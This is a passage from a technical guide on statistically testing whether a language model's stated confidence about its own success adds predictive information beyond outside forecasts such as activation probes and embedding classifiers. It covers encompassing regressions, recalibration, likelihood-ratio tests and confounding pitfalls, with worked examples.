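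| Predictor | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, boosted decision trees | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Embedding, logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the decision trees beat the probe for all six models, even though they used nothing from inside the model. The probe did better on new factual topics. An operator with many graded tasks of the same kind may therefore get a stronger baseline from an embedding, while a probe is the safer choice for unfamiliar tasks. Stated confidence was usually a weak predictor, but on simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe, which had been trained on a different kind of question.

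The probe worked reasonably well when trained on 160 graded answers, and with 2,560 it performed as well as it did with the full set of about 48,500. Training took under three minutes on a CPU, but running the models to collect activations took about 160 hours on GPUs.

None of these predictors worked well on maths word problems, but the probe and the two embedding predictors were trained only on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics and got AUCs between 0.64 and 0.85. Their probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A non-linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.76 at the highest setting. An operator who tried only the linear probe might therefore credit the self-assessment with information that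 a better probe would have found.

Much of a probe's accuracy can also come from the question. On ParaRel, Seo and colleagues' probe of Llama-3-8B had an AUC of 0.89, while their small embedding model reached 0.83. On subjects absent from the training data, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.58. Seo and colleagues subtract the embedding model's AUC from the probe's to estimate how much the probe gains from the model's own state, which gives 0.06 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The estimate is rough because AUCs aren't additive and the small embedding model may miss features of the question that the probe detects. Ashuach and colleagues also found that probes on other models' activations often did about as well as probes on the target's own.

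If a self-assessment adds information beyond a good probe, it uses something the probe missed, but this could be as ordinary as the model's token probabilities. Seo and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first tokens. Adding these to the probe raised its AUC on new ParaRel subjects from 0.70 to 0.76. The operator should therefore include token probabilities in the external predictor wherever they are available.

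### Out-of-fold forecasts

A predictor must not forecast tasks whose outcomes it has already learned from. Its forecasts for those tasks would look better than its forecasts for new ones, and the test could then miss information in the self-assessment. Setting aside half the record for testing would solve the problem but waste data. Out-of-fold prediction uses all of it. With 1,000 tasks, the operator could do the following:

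1. Divide the tasks into ten folds of about 100, keeping closely related tasks together.
2. Train the predictor on nine folds and use it to forecast the tenth.
3. Repeat this for each fold, until every task has a forecast from a predictor that never used its outcome.

The operator must also choose the predictor's settings, such as which layer of the model to probe, without using the fold being forecast. Ashuach and colleagues used nested folds, running a second round of the same procedure within each set of nine folds to choose the settings before forecasting the tenth. The same rule applies to the self-assessment if the operator converts it using past results, for example by replacing "95%" with the success rate on tasks where the model gave that answer.

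The folds should match how the operator will use the forecast. Ge and colleagues held out individual tasks, agents or entire benchmarks, depending on what they wanted to predict. An operator who expects more contracts from existing clients can hold out individual tasks. If the next contracts will come from new clients, it is better to hold out all of a client's tasks together. If several models have attempted the same task, all their attempts belong in the same fold.

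Very small folds can distort a base rate. Suppose two out of five tasks in a category succeed, and the operator forecasts each task from the success rate of the other four. Each success gets a forecast of 0.25, because one of the other four succeeded, and each failure gets 0.5. The forecasts rank every failure above every success. Larger folds with about the same share of successes in each, like those Ashuach and colleagues used, largely avoid this.

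### Recalibration on held-out data

An outside forecast can rank tasks well but state the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example, it gave 0.9 and 0.6 where the true success rates were 0.7 and 0.2, so a calibrated self-assessment appeared to improve on it without adding information. The operator should first correct the forecast using past outcomes. The simplest correction fits two numbers, a and b:

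corrected log-odds = a + b × (original log-odds)

Here a = −1.89 and b = 1.25 turn 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.7 and 0.2. A logistic regression that includes the forecast's log-odds makes this correction automatically. It can't correct a forecast that is, say, accurate at low probabilities but overconfident at high ones. That requires a method such as a spline, which fits a curve, or isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down.

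The correction also needs outcomes that are used neither to train the predictor nor in the test. Xiao and colleagues used 70% of each record for training, 5% for recalibration and 25% for testing. With 1,000 tasks, 5% would be only 50, so it is better to fit the correction to the out-of-fold forecasts from the inner round of nested folds.

Recalibration helps most when the forecasts are poorly calibrated. One of Xiao and colleagues' predictors had a calibration error of 0.146 because of a poor training setting. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.034, a spline to 0.052, and Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, only to 0.102. When they recalibrated predictors that were already accurate, the spline reduced the error by 0.002 on average, while isotonic regression increased it by 0.005 and Platt scaling by 0.013. The operator should therefore compare the corrected and uncorrected forecasts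 on the inner folds and keep whichever has the lower log loss.

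## Running the encompassing regression

The operator can now use the record of recalibrated outside forecasts, self-assessments and outcomes to test whether the self-assessments add information to the outside forecasts. Economists call this an encompassing test. One forecast encompasses another when adding the second to the first doesn't improve prediction, so the null hypothesis here is that the outside forecast encompasses the self-assessment.

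Suppose the record covers 1,000 tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, each forecast takes only two values. The outside forecast is 0.8 or 0.4, and the model's forecast of its own success is 0.9 or 0.6.

| | Model says 0.9 | Model says 0.6 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forecast 0.8 | 340 of 400 succeed (85%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Outside forecast 0.4 | 135 of 300 (45%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
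| All tasks | 475 of 700 (68%) | 125 of 300 (42%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The outside forecast is perfectly calibrated. The model is badly overconfident, since its answers average 0.81 and only 60% of the tasks succeed. But within each row, tasks with an answer of 0.9 succeed more often than tasks with an answer of 0.6.

### Three ways to weight the forecasts

Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare three regressions. Write y for the outcome, f1 for the outside forecast and f2 for the self-assessment. Leaving out the error term, they are:

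- Free weights: y = α + β1·f1 + β2·f2
- Weights that sum to one: y = α + (1 − β2)·f1 + β2·f2
- Weight on f1 fixed at one: y = α + f1 + β2·f2

The null hypothesis in each case is that β2 = 0. The fixed-weight form comes from Chong and Hendry's *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* (1986). With f1 moved to the left-hand side, this form regresses the outside forecast's error, y − f1, on the self-assessment, while the sum-to-one form regresses the same error on the difference between the two forecasts, f2 − f1.

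On the 1,000 tasks, the estimates of β2 are 0.58 with free weights, 0.22 when the weights sum to one, and 0.56 with the weight on f1 fixed. All three are positive here, but their signs can differ.

Clements and Harvey credit the case for free weights to a 1990 article by the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, argue that if both forecasts are pure noise, both weights should be zero, which is impossible if they must sum to one. They also object to leaving out the constant α. Suppose the model's answers of 0.9 and 0.6 were scattered over the 1,000 tasks at random. A regression on those answers alone, with no constant, would still give them a weight of 0.72, because only the weight can bring the predictions near the overall success rate of 60%.

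The restricted forms also go wrong when the outside forecast is miscalibrated. Suppose the self-assessment adds nothing, and the chance of success depends on the outside forecast as follows:

E[y | f1, f2] = a + b·f1

If b is below 1, the outside forecast is too extreme, and if b is above 1, it is too cautious. The fixed-weight form then gives the wrong answer in three steps:

1. The slope from regressing y − f1 on f2 is Cov(y − f1, f2) / Var(f2).
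2. The outcome is related to f2 only through f1, so Cov(y, f2) = b·Cov(f1, f2).
3. Subtracting Cov(f1, f2) gives β2 = (b − 1)·Cov(f1, f2) / Var(f2).

This is zero only if b = 1 or the two forecasts are uncorrelated. Two forecasts of the same tasks are nearly always correlated, because both tend to be lower for harder tasks. The same steps for the sum-to-one form give

β2 = (1 − b)·[Var(f1) − Cov(f1, f2)] / Var(f1 − f2)

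With free weights, the regression sets β1 = b and β2 = 0, which is correct.

To see the size of the problem, suppose the model's answers stay as they are in the table but success depends only on the row, at 80% and 40%, so the self-assessment adds nothing once the outside forecast is known. Suppose also that the outside forecast overstates the difference between the rows, giving 0.9 and 0.3, so that b is two-thirds. β2 is then −0.16 in the fixed-weight form and 0.30 in the sum-to-one form. The second result looks like added information, but it arises only because the outside forecast is too extreme and the sum-to-one form can't reduce the weight on f1 without increasing the weight on f2. If the outside forecast is too cautious instead, giving 0.7 and 0.5, the signs reverse, and β2 is 0.16 in the fixed-weight form and −0.31 in the sum-to-one form.

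Clements and Harvey found the same pattern in simulations. In one, the first forecast was miscalibrated and the second added nothing. With 500 forecasts and a 5% significance level, the sum-to-one form wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 33% of the time, the fixed-weight form 0.4%, and the free form 5%. The bias that prevents false alarms in the fixed-weight form also hides real information. In another simulation, where both forecasts were useful but too extreme, the fixed-weight form detected the second forecast's contribution in 58% of samples of 200, compared with 87% for the free form.

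The free form was also more reliable when the forecasts came from models fitted to little data, which matters because the operator's outside forecast probably comes from a fitted model. In simulations where the models were fitted to half as many observations as there were forecasts to test, the sum-to-one form gave false alarms about 14% of the time, while the free form's rate stayed near 5% except in very small samples. Clements and Harvey recommend free weights for practical use.

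#### A stricter null hypothesis

Some researchers test β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 jointly, instead of β2 = 0 alone, because they use a stricter definition of encompassing. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2020) say that the first forecast encompasses the second if the first, used unchanged, does at least as well as any weighted combination of the two.

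The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, a teaching case with artificial data, runs the free-weight regression on two forecasts of very different quality. The better forecast gets a weight of 0.852 (standard error 0.034). The worse one gets 0.012 (standard error 0.013), so it adds nothing detectable. But 0.852 is more than four standard errors below 1, so a joint test would reject the stricter null hypothesis only because the better forecast is too extreme. An operator deciding whether to ask the model for its self-assessment should therefore test β2 alone. The operator can correct miscalibration in the outside forecast separately, using past results and no input from the model.

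### The same test on log-odds

A straight-line regression is awkward for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. The free-weight form fitted to the 1,000 tasks is

probability of success = −0.42 + 0.91·f1 + 0.58·f2

For a new task with an outside forecast of 0.95 and a self-assessment of 0.99, it gives a probability of 1.02.

Logistic regression avoids this. Kamstra and Kennedy (1996), in *Combining Qualitative Forecasts Using Logit*, proposed it as a convenient way of combining forecasts of yes/no outcomes. The version to use here takes the log-odds of both forecasts:

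log-odds of success = α + β1·L(f1) + β2·L(f2), where L(p) is the log-odds of p

The weights are still unconstrained, and the null hypothesis is still β2 = 0. If the self-assessment adds nothing and the outside forecast needs only the two-number correction from the previous section, then α and β1 are that correction and β2 is zero.

*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025) provides an example of this regression. Billakanti and Shin converted each economic indicator into a yes/no warning of unusual weakness, then forecast whether the United States would be in recession 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, for each month from 1990 to 2024. To test whether a benchmark using the original indicators added anything, they regressed the actual outcomes on the log-odds of both sets of forecasts. At three months, their own forecast had a coefficient of 0.630, and the benchmark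 had 0.003, with a p-value of 0.96. The benchmark, which corresponds to the self-assessment here, added nothing detectable.

Billakanti and Shin used probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Probit coefficients are roughly 0.6 times as large as logistic ones, so their coefficient of 0.630 corresponds to about 1 in a logistic regression. The choice rarely matters for the test, but logistic regression is easier to interpret when the predictors are already log-odds.

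The choice between adding probabilities and adding log-odds can matter more. Clements and Harvey (2011), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show that whether one forecast encompasses another can depend on how the two are combined. The operator should therefore choose the form before seeing the results.

### Reading the coefficients

The log-odds of the outside forecasts are 1.39 for 0.8 and −0.41 for 0.4. The log-odds of the self-assessments are 2.20 for 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. Fitting the regression to the 1,000 tasks gives

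log-odds of success = −0.73 + 0.94·L(f1) + 0.46·L(f2)

For example, a task with an outside forecast of 0.4 and a self-assessment of 0.9 has log-odds of −0.73 − 0.38 + 1.02 = −0.09, or a probability of 0.48. Without the self-assessment, the forecast would be 0.40.

**The self-assessment's coefficient.** β2 measures how the actual odds of success vary with the model's self-assessment among tasks with the same outside forecast. When the self-assessment rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the stated odds rise sixfold, from 1.5 to 9. With β2 = 0.46, the actual odds are higher by a factor of 6^0.46, or about 2.3. The 95% confidence interval for β2 is 0.29 to 0.63 (standard error 0.086).

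The size of β2 depends on how widely the model spreads its self-assessments. If they were 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 on the same tasks, β2 would be 0.68, but the regression's predictions would be identical. An operator comparing two models or two prompts should therefore compare how much the self-assessment improves the predictions rather than the size of β2.

A large coefficient may also be very uncertain. In Billakanti and Shin's results at 12 months, one benchmark had a coefficient of 0.308 with a p-value of 0.24, while another had a coefficient of 0.077 with a p-value of 0.07.

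β1, the coefficient on the outside forecast, would be 1 if the regression used only that forecast, because the forecast is calibrated. Adding the self-assessment lowers β1 to 0.94 because the two share some information about the task. If β1 were zero and β2, the coefficient on the self-assessment, were not, the self-assessment would encompass the outside forecast, and the operator could use the self-assessment alone.

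The two coefficients add up to 1.40, which is fine because they need not sum to 1. If two calibrated forecasts relied on separate evidence, so that they were independent among successes and also among failures, both coefficients would be 1. Two independent reasons to expect success justify more confidence than either alone, and averaging the forecasts would miss this. In this example, replacing the model's 0.9 and 0.6 with the success rates of 0.68 and 0.42 makes the self-assessment calibrated and raises β2 to 0.76, which is still below 1 because the two forecasts rely partly on the same evidence.

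**The constant.** Here α is negative mainly because the model is overconfident. It says nothing about whether the self-assessment adds information.

#### Negative coefficients

If β2 is negative, success is less common at higher self-assessments among tasks with the same outside forecast. Suppose the 500 tasks with an outside forecast of 0.8 had turned out differently, with 308 successes out of 400 where the self-assessment was 0.9 and 92 out of 100 where it was 0.6. The coefficient for those tasks would be −0.69. The self-assessment would still be informative, because the operator could lower the forecast when the self-assessment is high.

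A negative coefficient doesn't show that the self-assessment is a bad forecast on its own. Fair and Shiller found significant negative weights on two respected commercial forecasts of US economic growth when they compared each with a survey of forecasters. The commercial forecasts came out early in the quarter and the survey in the middle, when there was more news. Fair and Shiller explain the result with a simple case:

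- The commercial forecast uses all the early information, X1.
- The best mid-quarter forecast would be X1 + X2, where X2 is the later news.
- Only a third of those surveyed use the news, so the survey's average is X1 + X2/3.

The regression can recover the best forecast by giving the survey a weight of 3 and the commercial forecast a weight of −2:

3·(X1 + X2/3) − 2·X1 = X1 + X2

The commercial forecast is as good as it could be given when it was made, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting it isolates the new information in the survey. A self-assessment could get a negative weight for the same reason if it mostly reflected how hard a task looks, while the outside forecast combined that difficulty with a muted version of some other signal.

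Many encompassing tests are one-sided tests for a positive β2, so they would miss both of these cases. The likelihood-ratio test detects a coefficient of either sign.

### The likelihood-ratio test, step by step

The test compares a regression that uses only the outside forecast with one that also uses the self-assessment. It is a nested comparison, meaning that the first regression is a special case of the second, and researchers have already run such comparisons on language models. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. Since log-likelihood is minus the number of tasks times the average log loss, this is the same as

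LR = 2n × (log loss with f1 alone − log loss with both)

A regression with one coefficient for the self-assessment assumes that the self-assessment changes the odds of success by the same factor in both rows of the table. The data suggest that the factor differs. When the outside forecast is 0.8, the odds of success are 3.8 times as high for tasks with a self-assessment of 0.9 as for tasks with a self-assessment of 0.6. When the outside forecast is 0.4, they are only 1.7 times as high. Adding a fourth coefficient, for the product of L(f1) and L(f2), allows the factor to differ. With four coefficients and four groups, the fitted probabilities equal the observed success rates, so the operator can do the whole calculation by hand.

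**Step 1** uses the outside forecast alone, and the fitted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. In a group where a share p succeeds and the forecast is p, the average log loss is −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), and the average Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

- Log loss: 0.5004 in the first row and 0.6730 in the second, an average of 0.5867
- Brier score: 0.16 and 0.24, an average of 0.200

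**Step 2: both forecasts.** The same formulas apply to each of the four groups.

| Outside forecast | Self-assessment | Tasks | Success rate | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 400 | 0.850 | 0.1275 | 0.4227 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.600 | 0.2400 | 0.6730 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 300 | 0.450 | 0.2475 | 0.6881 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 200 | 0.325 | 0.2194 | 0.6306 |

Weighting the groups by their number of tasks gives a Brier score of 0.193 and a log loss of 0.5689.

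**Step 3: the statistic.** Log loss falls by 0.01776, so LR = 2 × 1,000 × 0.01776 = 35.5.

The fourth step is to compute the p-value. The first regression fits two numbers and the second fits four, so the test has 2 degrees of freedom. If the self-assessment added nothing, the statistic LR would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. For this distribution, the p-value is exp(−LR/2), which here is about 2 in 100 million, so the operator can reject the null hypothesis.

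Adding a single coefficient for the self-assessment contributes 29.1 to the statistic, and letting its effect differ between the rows contributes the other 6.5. Each part has 1 degree of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 3.84. The evidence that the self-assessment adds information is very strong, and the evidence that it adds more on easier tasks is fairly good, with a p-value of about 0.01. When forecasts take many values, the regression with a single coefficient is the natural main test, and the operator can check for a varying effect afterwards.

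The next table gives the scores for each set of information when the operator uses it as well as possible.

| Information used | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Self-assessment alone | 0.226 | 0.643 |
| Outside forecast alone | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Both, one coefficient each | 0.194 | 0.572 |
| Both, with the effect free to vary | 0.193 | 0.569 |

The self-assessment is a much weaker forecast on its own than the outside forecast, but adding it still improves the outside forecast. The same test of whether the outside forecast adds to the self-assessment gives a statistic of 149, so neither forecast encompasses the other.

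Often only one of the two forecasts adds information to the other. Clements and Harvey compared forecasts of US recessions over 80 quarters, one set based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and the other on oil prices. The interest-rate forecasts added information to the oil-price forecasts, with p-values of 0.026 under the Brier score and 0.004 under log loss. The evidence that the oil-price forecasts added information to the interest-rate forecasts was weaker, with p-values of 0.111 and 0.060. They concluded that the interest-rate forecasts encompassed the oil-price forecasts, partly because their log-loss test tends to reject too often in small samples.

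### Scores on held-out tasks

Adding a predictor never worsens a logistic regression's log loss on the data used to fit it. With n tasks, a useless coefficient lowers that loss by about 1/(2n) on average, or 0.0005 with 1,000 tasks. It raises log loss on new tasks by about the same amount. The operator should therefore also report the change in log loss on new tasks.

With only four groups, leave-one-out forecasts are easy to calculate. Each task's forecast is the success rate of the other tasks in its group. In the first group, where 340 of 400 tasks succeeded, a successful task gets 339/399 and a failed one gets 340/399. The groups are large enough to avoid most of the distortion that very small folds cause.

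| | Outside forecast alone | Both | Improvement | Improvement on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.5887 | 0.5730 | 0.0157 | 0.0178 |
| Brier score | 0.2008 | 0.1948 | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |

The apparent improvement in log loss shrinks by about an eighth. With 100 tasks and the same success rates, the expected shrinkage would be ten times as large and would eliminate the improvement.

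For forecasts with many values, the operator can reuse the folds from the previous section to run the regression with and without the self-assessment, then take the difference in log loss for each task. In the example, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.006, so the held-out improvement of 0.0157 is 2.6 standard errors above zero. This is weaker evidence than the p-value from the likelihood-ratio test, because the differences vary a lot from task to task.

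The 100 tasks with an outside forecast of 0.8 and a self-assessment of 0.6 provide 59% of the improvement on the fitting data. Most of the value of asking this model therefore comes from the occasional tasks that look easy from outside but get a lower self-assessment.

The outside forecasts must also be out-of-fold. Fair and Shiller describe the extreme case, a forecasting model with so many parameters that it reproduces past outcomes perfectly. Even if that model were poor at forecasting new outcomes, the regression would give it a coefficient of 1 and its rival a coefficient of 0.

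A fall in log loss from 0.587 to 0.569 is hard to judge on its own. Dividing it by 0.673, the log loss from predicting the overall success rate for every task, gives 0.026 on the pseudo-R² scale that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used. In their study, stated confidence added less, 0.01, to another model's difficulty ratings. The improvement's practical value depends on how many of the operator's decisions it changes.

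### How many tasks the test needs

A test on a small record can easily miss useful information. Clements and Harvey simulated two equally useful forecasts and counted how often the free-weight test, judged by the Brier score, detected that the second added to the first. It did so in 25% of samples of 25 forecasts, 62% of samples of 100, 87% of samples of 200, and nearly all samples of 500.

Their log-loss test had the opposite problem in small samples. When the second forecast added nothing, the test should have rejected the null hypothesis 5% of the time, but it did so 11% of the time with 25 forecasts, 7.5% with 100, and 5.5% with 500. With fewer than a few hundred tasks, the operator shouldn't put much weight on a p-value just under 0.05.

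For the likelihood-ratio test with one coefficient, there is a convenient rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting the self-assessment's contribution at the 5% level, the operator needs roughly

n = 3.9 / (true improvement in log loss)

In the example, the improvement with one coefficient is about 0.014, so around 280 tasks would be enough. If the self-assessment added only 0.01 on the pseudo-R² scale and 60% of tasks succeeded, the improvement would be 0.0067 and the operator would need nearly 600 tasks. The rule assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten variants of one coding problem provide much less evidence than ten unrelated problems, so a record with many near-duplicates needs more tasks.

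## How the test gives false results, and the checks that expose them

The regression can attribute information to the self-assessment that the operator could have got elsewhere, and it can fail to detect information that the self-assessment contains. Restricting the weights can cause both errors. Testing only on items where models disagree causes a bias that the next section covers. Most other false results come from how the operator built the record.

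### Noisy outside forecasts

Suppose the outcome of a task depends only on its difficulty D, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across tasks. The outside forecast X and the self-assessment S are both readings of D with independent errors:

X = D + e1, where e1 has variance s1

S = D + e2, where e2 has variance s2

The model has no private information, because S contains only difficulty and noise. The regression still gives S some weight:

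1. The precision of a reading is one divided by its error variance, so X has precision 1/s1 and S has precision 1/s2.
2. Before either reading, the best guess for D is 0. The variance of D is 1, so this guess has precision 1.
3. The best linear estimate of D weights each source by its share of the total precision.

weight on S = (1/s2) / (1 + 1/s1 + 1/s2)

When both error variances are 1, S and X each get a weight of 1/3. Reducing s1, the error variance of the outside forecast X, to 0.1 lowers the weight on S to 1/12. That weight reaches zero only if X measures difficulty without error.

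S does improve this outside forecast in the regression. But a second outside rating with the same error variance would improve it just as much, so the result is no evidence of self-knowledge in the model.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with 120 simulated summer days. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, so the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to add information about deaths beyond the heat ratings in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

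The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the actual temperature. In the derivation above, reliability is 1/(1 + s), where s is the error variance, so an error variance of 1 means a reliability of 0.5, and 0.1 means 0.91. The next table shows how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly find that one measure adds information beyond another of the same reliability. The quantity being controlled for has the listed correlation with both the other predictor and the outcome.

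| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Collecting more data makes this problem worse. A larger sample can detect smaller associations, including the one that the noisy control failed to remove.

A positive result may be false if the self-assessment's contribution shrinks each time the operator improves the outside forecast. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, deliberately produced this pattern by using a US survey of 56,705 people to test the implausible idea that drinking alcohol directly causes inhalant misuse. With demographic and health controls, drinking was significantly associated with all 11 inhalants. Adding controls for marijuana,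 hallucinogen and cigarette use weakened the associations step by step, but three were still significant after more than 20 controls. When Press simulated survey answers that all depended on one hidden trait, the false association fell only in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of controls plus one.

Averaging several outside ratings reduces the noise just as slowly. With k independent ratings, each with an error variance of 1, s1 is 1/k and the weight on S is 1/(k + 2). The weight falls from 1/3 with one rating to 1/7 with five and 1/12 with ten. Repeated ratings from one model help less because they share some of their errors.

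The operator should also avoid rounding the outside forecast to a yes or no. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), one judge model's yes/no verdicts on grade-school maths had an AUC of 0.58, while the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUC of 0.87. A probe with an AUC of 0.87 would seem to outperform the judge by 0.29 if it were compared only with the verdicts, even though it did no better than the judge's probabilities.

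A more complete remedy is to include the noise in the statistical model. Structural equation models treat difficulty as an unobserved quantity and use several ratings to estimate how reliable each one is. With only one rating, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. They did this to test whether two agreeableness questionnaires each improved predictions of drug use beyond the other. Both did only when their assumed reliabilities were at least 0.92, but their actual reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

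Difficulty scores estimated from other models' results need the same care. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) shows that controlling for an item response theory score still leaves confounding, because the score is itself an estimate. Controlling for all the individual answers doesn't solve the problem either. Perrett and Kanopka propose estimating the hidden trait and the regression together, so that uncertainty about the trait carries through to the result.

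### Outside forecasts fitted on the test tasks

An external predictor that has already learned from the test outcomes can hide a useful self-assessment. Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A study of pre-validation*, measured a similar effect in data on 78 breast cancer patients. They used the activity of 4,918 genes to predict each patient's prognosis, then put this prediction into a logistic regression with six standard clinical measures.

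| | Gene predictor, z-score | Angioinvasion, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gene predictor fitted on the same patients | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Out-of-fold predictions | 1.10 | 0.031 |

When the gene predictor was fitted on the same patients used in the test, angioinvasion appeared to add nothing. When the test used out-of-fold predictions instead, angioinvasion was significant and the gene predictor was not. To check for this kind of overfitting, the operator can compare the outside predictor's log loss on its training tasks with its log loss on new ones. If the gap is large, its forecasts for the training tasks should not be used in the test.

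Out-of-fold forecasts remove most of the bias, but the usual p-value for the fitted predictor can still be wrong. Höfling and Tibshirani worked out the distribution of its test statistic when the predictor is a linear regression on p useless features, fitted by leaving out one item at a time. In large samples with no other predictors, the statistic follows

(C − p)/√C, where C has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom

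With 50 features, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis about 17% of the time. This affects the outside forecast's coefficient, β1, but affects β2 directly only if the operator has also used past outcomes to convert the self-assessments.

Höfling and Tibshirani proposed a permutation test instead. In *Pre-validation Revisited*, Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) point out that this test can fail when the features are correlated with the other predictors. A task's features are usually correlated with the model's self-assessment. They resample the items and repeat both stages each time, including fitting the predictor. The result also depends on how the items are divided into folds. For another gene predictor, Höfling and Tibshirani tried 100 random divisions into ten folds, and the usual test was significant in 66 of them. The operator should repeat the analysis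 with different folds and report how much the result varies.

### Pooled benchmarks and repeated questions

Suppose the record combines 500 tasks from an easy benchmark, where the model succeeds on 90%, with 500 from a hard one, where it succeeds on 30%. The model reports a 0.9 chance of success on every easy task and 0.5 on every hard one. The AUC of these self-assessments is 0.5 within each benchmark but 0.81 on the combined record. If the outside forecast doesn't distinguish the benchmarks, the self-assessment will appear to add information in the regression, even though the benchmark's name provides the same information.

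Real results show the same effect. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), a model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 overall, but its AUC on individual datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse which of two confidence methods looks better. The simplest remedy is to give each benchmark its own constant in both regressions and report the improvement for each one separately.

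The same thing can happen with individual problems when the record contains several attempts at each. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published result in which signals from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning seemed to predict its success. The AUC was 0.849 across all attempts, but 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. The early signals had identified which problems were easy. The two kinds of comparison combine as

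overall AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems)

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. This share is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of pairs came from different questions. One confidence measure had an AUC of 0.80 overall and 0.58 within questions.

Comparing attempts at the same problem is a good check on a self-assessment made during or after the attempt. It doesn't work for one made beforehand, because the model has seen only the question and has no information about how a particular attempt will go. The check for an advance self-assessment is to compare it with a strong external forecast based on the question.

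Paraphrased tasks make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the previous section were 100 problems with ten wordings each. If the contributions that wordings of the same problem make to the test have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 times what the test assumes, and the 1,000 tasks provide only as much information as about 122 independent ones. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic of 35.5 by 8.2 gives about 4.3, below the 5% threshold of 5.99. Before trusting a small p-value, the operator should resample whole problems instead of individual tasks, or use standard errors that allow for the grouping.

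### Testing the difference in AUC

Adding the self-assessment to the outside forecast raises the AUC in the 1,000-task example from 0.708 to 0.745. Many researchers test whether such an increase is significant, often after testing the coefficient, and the two tests frequently give conflicting results. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study of whether body mass index helps to predict high-grade prostate cancer. The coefficient for body mass index had a p-value of 0.001, but the AUC rose only from 0.718 to 0.725, and that increase had a p-value of 0.6.

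Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients to compare two tests of whether a new marker improves prediction. When the marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as it should. The DeLong test, which is the usual test for comparing AUCs, did so at most 0.6% of the time. In one simulation with a useful marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected its contribution 91% of the time and the DeLong test 36%. They concluded that the AUC comparison has "vastly inferior statistical properties".

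In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) replied that Vickers and colleagues' simulation had misused the DeLong test. The test is meant to compare two fixed formulas on new data, but the simulation fitted the formulas on the same patients it tested them on. When Chen and colleagues simulated the test as intended, the false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.4%. They also showed that a different test of AUC, which assumes normally distributed predictors, was about as powerful as the likelihood-ratio test.

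The reply defends AUC as a measure, but both papers agree that the DeLong test shouldn't use the fitting data. The likelihood-ratio test's null hypothesis is that the self-assessment has a zero coefficient in the population, while the null hypothesis of the DeLong test on new tasks is that two particular fitted formulas rank tasks equally well. The likelihood-ratio test is better suited to the operator's question, and requiring both tests to be significant would only make a real contribution easier to miss.

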